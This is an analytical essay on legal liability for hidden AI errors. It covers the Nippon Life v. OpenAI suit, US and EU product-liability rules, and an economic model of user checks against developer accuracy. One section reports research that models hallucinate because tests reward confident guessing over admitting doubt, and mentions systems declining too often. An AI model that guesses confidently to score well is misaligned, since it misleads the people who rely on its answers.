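A pending case in Chicago shows how poorly existing legal claims fit a chatbot's wrong answer. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and promised never to pursue it again. A year later, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. According to the allegations described in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she then uploaded his messages to ChatGPT, asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and was told that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and allegedly used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, including one with an invented citation.

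The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that it interfered with the settlement, assisted an abuse of the court process and practised law without a licence. Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The main loss it alleges is legal costs.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for faulty filings, as Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice but cannot have the knowledge or intent these claims require. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, formed the necessary intent through how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because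 it monitors conversations. The motion was still pending on 9 October 2026.

A legal database is useful for legal work and has no intentions, so OpenAI can say the same of ChatGPT without the inconsistency Kalish accuses it of. OpenAI's emphasis on access to justice does make it harder for the company to deny that it expected people to use ChatGPT in lawsuits. But a claim for interference with a contract normally requires proof that the defendant knew about the contract and deliberately encouraged a breach. Victims of hidden errors could rarely prove either, so such a claim would be useless to most of them.

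Dela Torre's error was also not hidden in the sense used here, because her own lawyer had told her, correctly according to Nippon Life, that the case was closed. She may have had understandable reasons to distrust him, but she had an independent source and could have asked a second lawyer. Nippon Life could recognise the baseless filings at once but still had to pay lawyers to answer them. Kalish cites two recent studies in which more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers showed signs of AI writing, so other parties facing such filings are probably paying similar costs.

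Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon Life should have brought a product claim. Its proposed alternative design would not draw legal conclusions about a user's situation and would disclose what information the system lacks, such as the status of the user's case. The second feature is easier to defend. A chatbot that refused every personal legal question would prevent some bad filings, but it would be useless to a tenant asking whether her landlord can evict her next week. The article also doesn't explain how a product claim would overcome the rule against recovery for purely economic losses.

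A case involving physical injury would be a better test. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He avoids the problem of economic loss, but he still has to show that ChatGPT's answers are part of a product and not just content.

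### Proposals in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill from U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle several of these disputes. It would classify AI systems as products and create a claim in federal court. It would also count financial and reputational injury as harm, which could help the designer with the tax penalty. According to the National Law Review, treating AI systems as products would rule out possible immunity arguments under Section 230.

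Under the bill, a claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour, so a developer would struggle to argue that nobody had designed the error. To prove careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The strict liability provision does not repeat that requirement, so courts would have to decide whether claimants could avoid it by suing under that provision.

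Courts could also infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the incident was the kind that a defect ordinarily causes. This would help if a chatbot recommended a thousand times the normal dose. It would help the woman with melanoma less, because even a good app sometimes misses a melanoma.

The bill would protect most deployers. A hospital that used an AI system as intended could have the claim against it dismissed if the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital could be liable in its place. Developers and deployers could not use their terms to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue includes only individuals and government lawyers. Mrs Lacey's law firm therefore apparently could not sue the maker of the research tool, although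 she could.

PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as introduced in late August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Illinois lawmakers received a similar proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), in February. Tsalidis (2026), in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, offers states a model bill that would classify the most advanced AI models as products and authorise joint and several liability among the companies involved.

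Other federal proposals concern different harms or would limit what states can do. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. That bill would not help someone who relied on a wrong answer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft reported in September would do the same but would also give AI companies a duty of care, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

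The wording of such a law is crucial for victims of hidden errors. A law that overrides only statutes written for AI, such as Colorado's, would leave ordinary negligence and product claims intact. One that also overrode state tort law could leave victims with no claim unless Congress created a federal one. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give stronger protection.

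Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal law generally bars patients from challenging a medical device's design in state court if the device passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, and their developers usually don't get this protection.

### The case against wider liability

Critics of wider liability can argue that it is an expensive way to help people. Suppose a million people a year use a skin app that misses 100 melanomas that no better design would catch, and each missed melanoma causes a loss of $200,000. Compensating everyone would cost $20 million, or $20 per user. If lawyers, experts and insurers cost as much again, the price of a $5 app would have to rise to $45. Some people will not pay that, and those without a doctor may then have nobody to look at their moles, so some melanomas the app would have caught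 may go undiagnosed.

An academic paper summarised in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* argues that mainstream theory is biased in favour of strict liability for businesses because it leaves out how far expanding liability would raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance. Health insurance can often pay for treatment without proof of a defect.

Hyperdimensional adds that much American innovation, from vaccines to rocket launches, has depended on limits on liability. The essay compares tort litigation to a casino in which only the luckiest claimants win large sums. It favors contracts that AI systems negotiate for each use, with compensation for third parties and minimum standards set by lawmakers. In return, developers would get protection from tort claims. A hospital would get less generous terms than a florist because its use is riskier.

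The cost argument is persuasive against making developers pay for every error. It is much weaker against a rule that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, because the company would owe no compensation for the 100 unavoidable misses, although it might still have to defend some lawsuits. Contracts may work well between companies that can measure error rates and bargain over them, but they handle hidden errors poorly when one side is a consumer. The woman with the app can't negotiate a fair price for a risk she has no way to estimate, and the essay concedes that developers would have to publish basic information about reliability.

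### Three errors under both systems

The table assumes that each error happened after the PLD's rules took effect in the claimant's country and that no new US federal law applies.

| Error | Law | Who probably pays | What the claimant must prove | Whether detectability matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer app misses melanoma | EU | The app company, if the app was defective | Defect, injury and causation, with help from presumptions | Mainly if the company argues that she was partly at fault |
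| | US | The app company, if the court accepts a product or negligence claim | A defect, usually with a safer design, or carelessness; also injury and causation | Yes, for her own fault and for what the company had to warn about |
| Lawyer files an invented citation | EU | The lawyer | Breach of the lawyer's duty and a resulting loss, under national law | Yes, because the lawyer could easily have checked |
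| | US | The lawyer; the toolmaker only in unusual cases | The lawyer's carelessness, and that the client would otherwise have done better | Yes, for the same reason |
| Chatbot gives wrong tax advice | EU | Usually the taxpayer | Breach of contract or fault, under national law | Often, depending on the national rule |
| | US | Usually the taxpayer | A broken promise, or careless information that she was justified in relying on | Yes, because it affects whether her reliance was justified |

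The two systems differ most over the skin-cancer app. Even so, the woman has a good argument in both if test records show that the app did far worse on pale melanomas than on dark ones, and the company could have fixed this with more pictures of pale moles.

Her case is weaker if no company knows how to build a better app. Her design claim fails in a US state that requires her to show an alternative design. In the EU, she can still argue that the public was entitled to expect a better app, although that argument is disputed.

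The results are much more similar when the loss is only financial, because product law seldom helps the client with the invented citation or the designer with the tax penalty. In both places, they do best if they can sue a human adviser. The client still has to show what the false citation cost her, and national rules on this can produce very different results. If she had a 40% chance of winning €100,000, French courts could award her €40,000 for the lost chance. In most US states she would get nothing, because she must show that she would probably have won.

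### Differences in rules and in procedure

Some of the rules themselves differ. The PLD treats software as a product, whereas an American claimant may have to argue the point state by state. The PLD also sets out when courts must presume a defect or causation, and it makes a developer liable for the whole loss even if a careless doctor contributed. American states vary on both points. But they often allow punitive damages when a company knowingly ignored a danger, while the PLD provides only compensation.

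American claimants have broad rights of discovery and can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath before trial. In the EU, the court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. An American who has plausibly alleged a claim may therefore learn more about the app's failures than a European could, though the PLD's presumptions partly make up for the European's disadvantage.

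In the US, a jury usually decides whether the app was defective and how much to award for the injury. In most EU countries judges decide, which probably makes awards more predictable. Juries can be generous to a sympathetic patient, but they can be hard on her if they think she should have seen a doctor, even when she had no reason to doubt the app.

Whether a case reaches court depends largely on money. Many American injury lawyers take a contingency fee, often about a third of what the client recovers, and charge no fee if the client loses. A $300,000 claim over a late cancer diagnosis could bring the lawyer $100,000, which may justify hiring experts to examine the app. The designer's $3,000 tax penalty would bring only $1,000, so no lawyer is likely to take the case. Most EU countries restrict such fees and make the losing side pay at least part of the winner's costs. These rules make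 it riskier to sue over an error that is hard to prove, but cheaper to pursue a small claim that is certain to succeed.

American claimants can sometimes combine small losses in a class action. If 10,000 people lost $3,000 each because of the same wrong tax advice, their claims would total $30 million. But many companies' terms of service require private arbitration and forbid class actions, and US courts generally enforce these clauses. The AI LEAD Act would prohibit terms that restrict where or how people can sue over AI harm. Without such a law, Americans with small losses may be unable to use the procedures that are supposed to make suing easier in the United States.

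## How liability changes what developers and users do

Damages can't undo a late cancer diagnosis, so it matters whether a liability rule would have led someone to prevent the delay. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how liability affects the precautions people take, and some now apply the same methods to AI errors.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", roughly the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents, which includes injuries, precautions, the burden of bearing large losses alone, and the legal system. Under the test he proposed with J. T. Hirschoff in 1972, a court would ask only which party was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis"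 and to act on the result. It wouldn't have to decide whether the defendant should have prevented the accident.

Pardolesi and Tassone describe a 2003 case from Venice in which a girl fell against the glass wall of her school gym and was badly hurt. The court held the education authorities liable, reasoning that they could control the risk, while the girl could do nothing about it except perhaps give up gym class. The woman with the skin-cancer app is in a similar position. Leaving the loss with her can't make her better at judging moles, though it might make her stop using the app.

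The test is harder to apply when both sides can reduce the harm. A lawyer can look up a citation, but the toolmaker can also make its system invent fewer of them. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that if injurers always pay in full, victims have no financial reason to be careful. The usual remedy is to deny compensation to careless victims. Victims then take care to keep their claims, and injurers take care because they expect to pay careful victims. A negligence rule can also motivate both sides, because injurers take reasonable care to avoid paying and victims take care to limit the losses they still bear. But courts need to know how much care is worthwhile, and their mistakes may lead people to take too much or too little.

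Negligence law also works poorly for precautions that courts can't assess. Shavell's example is research and development. A judge can find out whether the app company tested its product, but can hardly tell whether another year of research would have produced a better one. Under strict liability, the company has to weigh the cost of that research against the damages it expects to pay, even if no court examines the decision.

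### A model of checking and accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer, a professional user and a third party whom the user's decision may harm. Suppose the user is a doctor who asks an AI system whether to choose a safe, established medicine or an operation that benefits her more but harms some patients.

With probability p, the system works from sound information and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates, giving a plausible answer based on false information, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. (Here p stands for accuracy, not the share of wrong outputs as in the earlier formula.) If the system recommends operating, the doctor can pay for a check, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. If it does, she knows that the recommendation is worthless, but not which treatment is right. An earlier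 version of the paper (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who notices that an AI-designed bridge is too low for ships to pass under.

The paper illustrates the model with the numbers below, shown here as thousands of dollars to make them easier to picture.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Doctor's gain from operating | $4,000 |
| H | Patient's loss if the operation does harm | $20,000 |
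| d | Doctor's own loss in that case, through her reputation and her concern for the patient | $4,000 |
| q | Probability that operating would harm a given patient | 0.3 |
| k | Cost of a check | $200 |
| m | Detection rate | 0.8 |
| p | Accuracy | Varies |

Without AI, a doctor who had to pay for the harm would not operate, because her expected loss would be $7,200 (0.3 × $24,000) and her gain would be $4,000.

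### When a check is worth its cost

If the doctor is liable, she will check at some level of accuracy only if:

m/k ≥ q(H + d) / (V[q(H + d) − V])

The left side is the detection rate divided by the cost of a check. The right side is calculated at the point where the doctor is undecided between operating and not operating, because a check is most useful to her there. In thousands of dollars, q(H + d) is 7.2, so the right side is 7.2 / (4 × 3.2), or 0.5625. Multiplying by the $200 cost of a check (0.2 in these units) gives a minimum detection rate of 0.1125. If checks find fewer than about 11% of hallucinations, the doctor won't check, however accurate the system is. Making her liable then doesn't lead her to check, and it doesn't make the system more accurate either, because the developer pays nothing.

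A detection rate of 0.8 easily meets the condition, but the doctor still checks only over a certain range of accuracy. Writing X for q(H + d) − V, which is 3.2 here, the limits of that range are:

lower limit = [(1 − m)X + k] / [(1 − m)X + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)] = 0.84 / 6.16 ≈ 0.14

upper limit = [mX − k] / [mX − k + 2(1 − q)k] = 2.36 / 2.64 ≈ 0.89

Below 0.14, the system is so poor that she ignores it and prescribes the medicine. Above 0.89, she follows it without checking.

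| | Accuracy 0.8 | Accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to operate | 660 | 680 |
| Hallucinations among them | 100 | 50 |
| Hallucinations that checks find | 80 | 40 |
| Harmful operations avoided | 24 | 12 |
| Loss avoided | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| Gain given up where the AI was right by luck | $224,000 | $112,000 |
| Cost of checking | $132,000 | $136,000 |
| Net benefit of checking | $124,000 | −$8,000 |

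When the system's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the doctor stops checking and harms 15 patients instead of six. Under the model, the change still counts as an improvement because she performs more successful operations and saves the cost of checking.

The calculation includes the cost of checking every recommendation, as the fifth step of the detectability test requires. An error can therefore become undetectable in the legal sense used here because the system has improved. The doctor would have had an 80% chance of finding the error, but a court that blamed her for not checking would in effect expect her to spend $136,000 to save $128,000.

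If a check cost only $10, as a quick database search might, the upper limit would rise to about 0.995. This supports the courts' strict treatment of lawyers who file invented citations, because even a research tool that seldom invents cases would not excuse a lawyer from running that search.

### What the developer gains from accuracy

A liable doctor bears all the consequences, so she has good reason to check the right recommendations. But in the model, buyers can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy. They know only the starting accuracy that existing technology provides. Because a developer couldn't charge more for an improved system, it invests nothing when the doctor is liable.

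If the developer is liable and the doctor doesn't check, the probability of harm is q(1 − p)/2, because operating must be harmful to the patient (probability q), the system must hallucinate (1 − p), and it must happen to recommend operating (1/2). Raising accuracy reduces expected damages at a rate of qH/2, which is 3 in the example, so each extra percentage point of accuracy saves the developer $30 per patient.

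If the doctor checks, she catches most of the hallucinations before they reach a patient, and the developer's gain falls to (1 − m)qH/2, which is 0.6, or only $6 per percentage point. But a doctor with the stakes in the example would never check if the developer always paid the damages. Operating on every patient would cost her an average of 0.3 × $4,000, or $1,200, for a gain of $4,000. Her own stake, d, would have to be about $14,200 before she had a reason to check.

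Liability therefore encourages users to check for errors and developers to improve accuracy. The next table compares user and developer liability for 1,000 patients, using the paper's formula for the cost of improving accuracy. Value means the gains from operating minus harm, checking costs and the developer's investment.

| Starting accuracy | Doctor liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Doctor checks. Value $0.20 million, 24 injuries | Developer doesn't sell the system |
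| 0.5 | Doctor checks. Value $1.12 million, 15 injuries | Accuracy rises to 0.63, no checks. Value $0.99 million, 55 injuries |
| 0.8 | Doctor checks. Value $2.04 million, 6 injuries | Accuracy rises to 0.89, no checks. Value $2.19 million, 16 injuries |
| 0.9 | No checks. Value $2.36 million, 15 injuries | Accuracy rises to 0.98, no checks. Value $2.60 million, 3 injuries |

Developer liability becomes the better rule at a starting accuracy of about 0.65. More generally, the paper's Proposition 2 states that user liability can be better only where it leads people to make worthwhile checks, and that developer liability is always better once the technology is accurate enough. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

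At a starting accuracy of 0.8, though, developer liability has the higher value despite ten more injuries. In the model, each injury is a monetary loss that the benefits of additional operations can offset. Anyone who doubts that $20,000 makes up for the injury has a reason to keep user liability for longer.

The comparison also changes if the decision is less risky. If operating would harm fewer than one patient in six, the doctor would operate even without AI, so she follows a recommendation to operate without checking it, whoever is liable. Developer liability is always better in such cases, because it improves accuracy without weakening her incentive to check.

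### When one side's care weakens the other's

A doctor with a large enough reputational stake sometimes checks even when the developer is liable, but not always when she should. Suppose d is $15,000. She would check at accuracies between 0.22 and 0.95 if she were liable, but between 0.05 and 0.42 if the developer were. Developer liability therefore leads her to skip checks she should make between 0.42 and 0.95. Between 0.05 and 0.22, she checks and sometimes operates when she should ignore such a poor system. This second error is the excessive checking in the paper's Proposition 1.

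In De Chiara and colleagues' model, developer liability cannot make a user too cautious, although they also claim that it can. They argue that she would expect not to check the AI's output and would therefore avoid using it. But a doctor who is willing to check and then operate when she has to pay the damages is at least as willing when someone else pays them. The paper's conditions for excessive caution could hold only if checks found more than 100% of hallucinations, which is impossible.

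Better error detection can backfire (Proposition 3). When users care enough about their reputation to check for errors, a liable developer may choose between investing heavily in accuracy, so that users no longer need to check, and investing a little while users catch most of the errors. If the detection rate rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the developer's gain from each point of accuracy falls from $6 to $3 when users check. This makes investing a little more attractive, even where heavy investment would be better overall.

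A larger reputational stake can also reduce accuracy. Cautious users may refuse to rely on a system unless it is very accurate, and if they know that the developer has no incentive to make it that accurate, the developer may not invest at all. Better starting technology can even do damage if it leads users to stop checking too soon.

### Making users liable unless they checked

A compromise would make the doctor liable if she didn't check the AI's output and the developer liable if she did. It resembles Shavell's rule that careless victims lose their compensation, except that here the careless person is the doctor rather than the victim.

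The compromise can work better than either simple rule. At a starting accuracy of 0.5, it produces a value of $1.19 million in the example, compared with $1.12 million under user liability and $0.99 million under developer liability. The doctor checks, and the developer has some reason to improve accuracy because it pays for the hallucinations she misses. According to Proposition 4, simple user liability can still be the best of the three rules only if all of these conditions hold:

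1. Checks find enough hallucinations to justify their cost.
2. The starting accuracy is in the range where a liable user would check.
3. The user's reputational stake is small.
4. Courts can't establish what a check found.

The last condition may often hold, since a log can record that a doctor opened a source but not whether she understood it. In the example, a doctor who only had to prove that she had checked would pay $200 for the check to avoid a possible $20,000 in damages, then operate even if she found a hallucination. According to the paper, proving such things in court may be unreasonably expensive.

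Users may also check too much. Even if courts could see the results, the doctor would keep checking until the system's accuracy reached 0.93, although checking stops being worthwhile at 0.89. Once the system was accurate enough for her to stop, the developer would no longer be liable and would have no reason to improve it. The compromise therefore works better for moderately accurate systems than for very accurate ones.

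For errors that are hard to find, the rule can lead to pointless checks. Suppose operating would harm only one patient in ten, so the doctor would operate anyway, and the system's accuracy is 0.5. After the system recommends operating, the risk of harm is about 3.6%. A check won't change her decision, but it makes the developer liable unless it finds a hallucination. She gains from checking if:

H > k / [(1 − m) × 0.036]

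Suppose the possible harm is $20,000. With a detection rate of 0.8, the user wouldn't check, because the harm would have to exceed about $28,000 to make checking worthwhile. With a detection rate of 0.1, she would check, because the threshold is only about $6,200. A check protects her better from liability when it is less likely to find the error, so a court applying such a rule would need to ask whether the check had a realistic chance of finding the error, not just whether the user carried it out.

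### If buyers could see accuracy

The case for developer liability depends heavily on assuming that buyers can't see what the developer has invested. If they could, user liability would produce the best possible result in the model. A liable doctor who checks would pay about $31 more per patient for each additional percentage point of accuracy. The developer would raise accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.64, the doctor would still check, and the value would be $1.33 million, more than under any of the rules above.

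In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) found that making users of products such as cars and guns liable leads them to use the products carefully and to pay for worthwhile safety features, as long as they can pay for the harm they cause and can see how safe a product is when they buy it. If users can't pay in full, Hay and Spier would generally have them pay what they can and the manufacturer pay the rest. A solo lawyer, for instance, would be liable up to the limit of her assets, and the maker of her research tool would cover any shortfall.

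But this arrangement can harm careful users. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01, but each causes $300 of harm and can't pay for it. If the manufacturer has to pay, the average harm of $3 raises the price to $13. The safe buyers then stop buying, so the price rises to $310 and only the dangerous buyers remain. A toolmaker that had to pay for harm caused by careless law firms could drive away careful firms in the same way, unless it could charge the careful ones less.

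Developers can also reassure buyers by accepting liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material from its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage adoption and commit the company to investing more, because it will have to pay if its system infringes copyright.

Buyers of most AI products can judge accuracy only imperfectly. An independent test may help a hospital that treats patients like those in the test. It helps a consumer less if a mole-checking app performs worse with her phone's camera or on her type of mole. A developer may also improve performance on the cases that appear in public tests and neglect the rest.

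### Unpaid damages and other limits of the model

In the model, victims receive full compensation. In practice they often don't, because they never learn what caused their injury, can't afford to sue, or have a financial loss that product law doesn't cover. If the doctor expected to pay for only half the harm, she would not spend $200 on a check at any accuracy level in the example, because her expected liability would be too small to justify it.

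The same arithmetic applies if a court splits the damages between user and developer. With an equal split, the doctor would have too little at stake to check, and the developer's gain from accuracy would halve to $15 per percentage point. At a starting accuracy of 0.5, an equal split would produce less value than making either one fully liable. Comparative fault avoids some of this problem if a careful doctor pays nothing and a careless one pays a large share.

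Shavell proposes increasing damages in successful claims to make up for the harms that go uncompensated. If victims win compensation for only one harmful error in four, quadrupling the damages restores the developer's incentive to prevent errors. But courts would have to estimate how many errors never came to light, which is especially difficult when users can't detect them. Higher damages also don't help if the developer can't pay them. A start-up with $1 million in assets has little more to lose from a $50 million judgment than from a $1 million one.

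The model leaves out legal costs. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. If legal costs equalled damages in the earlier comparison, and nobody changed their behaviour in response, user liability would be better at a starting accuracy of 0.8, with $1.92 million against $1.87 million for developer liability. Developer liability would still be better at 0.9, where it leaves few injuries to litigate.

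Users in the model also estimate accuracy correctly and catch the same share of hallucinations no matter how rare they are. The experiments described earlier suggest that real users are often overconfident and may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Both tendencies weaken the case for relying on user liability, particularly for systems that are usually right.

### Errors that checks seldom find

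In the model, when checks find too few errors to justify their cost, developer liability is never worse than user liability, and it is better whenever it leads the developer to improve accuracy. Suppose the detection rate is zero and the starting accuracy is 0.5. If the doctor is liable, she operates without checking, and 1,000 patients suffer 75 injuries. If the developer is liable, accuracy rises to 0.63, injuries fall to 55, and the value rises from $0.60 million to $0.99 million.

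The skin-cancer app differs from this example because the user is also the person harmed. De Chiara and colleagues show that if users bear all the harm themselves, having no liability rule is equivalent to user liability. The woman already wants to avoid a late diagnosis, so leaving her without compensation can't make her check more effectively. It only removes the company's financial reason to make improvements that buyers can't see.

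Users still decide whether to use AI, and Selbst argues that they should be judged on that decision when they couldn't have detected the error.

The analysis assumes that the developer can't change the detection rate, which is its most important omission for undetectable errors. In practice, a developer can make errors easier to find by linking to sources, showing which files an agent skipped, or flagging doubtful answers. In the example, at an accuracy of 0.5, each extra percentage point of detection is worth $8 per patient if the doctor checks. But the developer gains nothing from the improvement if the doctor is liable and can't see it before she buys. The developer also gains nothing if it is always liable, because then she doesn't check.

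If the doctor is liable unless she checked, and courts can see what the check found, she has a reason to check and the developer pays for the hallucinations she misses. Each extra percentage point of detection then saves the developer $15 per patient. That is more than the $8 the improvement is worth overall, because the developer ignores the benefits patients and doctors lose when a check leads the doctor to reject a recommendation that was right by luck. The rule could therefore encourage developers to spend too much on detection, but it is the only one of the three that gives them a reason to spend anything on it.

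## Rules that would reward making errors detectable

A developer can reduce the harm from wrong answers by giving fewer of them or by making them easier to detect. Ordinary liability mostly rewards prevention. In the previous section's economic model, only the rule that made users liable unless they checked gave developers any reason to spend money on making errors detectable. Several other legal rules could also give them a reason, but some would reward paperwork instead.

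### Four ways to expose an error

- A checkable source lets the user compare the answer with something the model didn't write, such as a court's own copy of a decision.
- A reliable confidence signal shows her which answers to check first.
- A system that declines to answer leaves a visible gap instead of a hidden error, so she knows that she still needs to ask someone.
- A record of an agent's steps shows which files it opened and what it changed, so that a person or a program can compare the work with the agent's report.

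Models rarely signal that an answer may be wrong unless someone asks them to. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. These high error rates suggest that the questions were difficult. A hedge is therefore a reason to check an answer, but users can't assume an answer is right because it lacks one. When a question lacked essential details, only 5.7% of the attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

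### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the way developers test their models. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure of an answer still expects 0.1 points from guessing, so she should never leave a blank. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

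Nine of the ten popular tests examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but could still rank that answer below an otherwise fair one containing invented facts. On such tests, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

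p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance p that the answer is right is greater than the confidence target t. A wrong answer loses one point for a 50% target, three for 75% and nine for 90%. Kalai and colleagues want to add these targets to the main tests, because a separate hallucination test does little good while the well-known rankings still reward guessing. (Their paper prints a penalty of two for the 75% target, but its formula gives three.) OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer.

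Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made the case again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Some testers now penalise wrong answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis says its index of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. In the company's autumn 2026 ranking, *All evaluations*, Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54 points. Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46, although it gave the most right answers (68%). If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong and Gemini 4 Carbon at most 14%.

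Deducting one point for each wrong answer still rewards a model for answering when it is 51% sure, which is far too low for a drug dose. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before answering, deducts four points, so a model gains by answering only when it is more than 80% sure. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four of the most widely used older tests still give no credit for declining to answer.

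Damages can work like the penalty in these tests. Suppose a developer gains $1 from each right answer, gains nothing when its system declines, and pays an average of $4 in damages for each wrong answer. The developer profits from answering only when the system is more than 80% sure. If half the victims never sue, the average payment falls to $2 and the threshold drops to about 67%.

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a test to match its penalties to real-world harm, because harm depends on the application and the user. Damages match harm automatically, since a developer owes more for a wrong dose than for a wrong film date. But a developer that is liable for wrong answers and not for declining to answer may make its system decline too often, and a patient who gets no answer can be worse off than one who gets an answer that is 75% likely to be right.

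### Lower liability for checkable outputs

The most direct rule would reduce a developer's share of the loss when the output gave the user a real means of finding the error. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes something close to this for professional users. Developers would have to display sources, confidence estimates and warnings about subjects that the training data barely covers. If a legal research tool presented an invented case as a real one it had retrieved, its developer could be liable for negligent misrepresentation, but most of the fault would be the lawyer's if the tool labelled the citation as unverified and included an instruction to look it up.

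A developer can attach a label to every citation for free, which turns the label into a standing notice. It would be better to tie the reduction in the developer's liability to how often users find the error with the help provided. Suppose a client loses $100,000 because her lawyer ignored a link that, in tests, led 70% of lawyers to the error. A court could charge the lawyer $70,000 and the developer $30,000. If the error was a false quotation deep inside a real decision, and the link led only 20% of lawyers to it, the developer would owe $80,000. A lawyer who followed the link and read the decision with reasonable care, but still missed the error, would owe nothing.

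The makers of legal research tools and coding agents would gain most, because their users can often check the output. The maker of the skin-cancer app would get no reduction in liability for an error about an ordinary-looking mole, since no link or label would help the woman judge it at home, unless it found another way to expose the error, such as a flag that sends her to a doctor. Developers would keep their full incentive to prevent errors that users cannot detect.

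Developers could game the rule by testing their links on unusually careful experts, or by hiding the one useful source among 30 others. The developer should therefore have to prove that ordinary users, with ordinary deadlines, find this kind of error. The reduction should apply only between the developer and the professional. A patient whose doctor ignored a flag had no chance to check anything, and should be able to recover her whole loss from either the doctor or the developer.

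### Immunity in return for disclosure

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, is a U.S. Senate bill that would give developers immunity from civil liability for errors that occur when licensed professionals use their AI products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would need to provide three things:

1. A public "model card" describing the product's training data sources, test methods, performance and limitations.
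2. The public "model specification", meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden ones.
3. Clear documentation for professionals of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

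Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill on 12 June 2025. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that professionals would still have a duty to verify outputs and that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI".

Better documents would help when they describe a kind of error that a professional can recognise. But suppose a model card gives only the rate at which an AI system misses tumours, 5%, and the missed tumours share no visible feature. A doctor who relies on a false all-clear is probably not negligent, and the developer is immune because it disclosed the rate. The patient gets no compensation, even if the developer could have halved the rate at little expense.

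Once a developer has disclosed enough, the bill also gives it no further reason to prevent or expose errors. The developer could list every conceivable failure and leave professionals to guess which ones matter. The bill measures a model card against those of "industry peers", so a vague card may be enough if the whole industry publishes vague cards.

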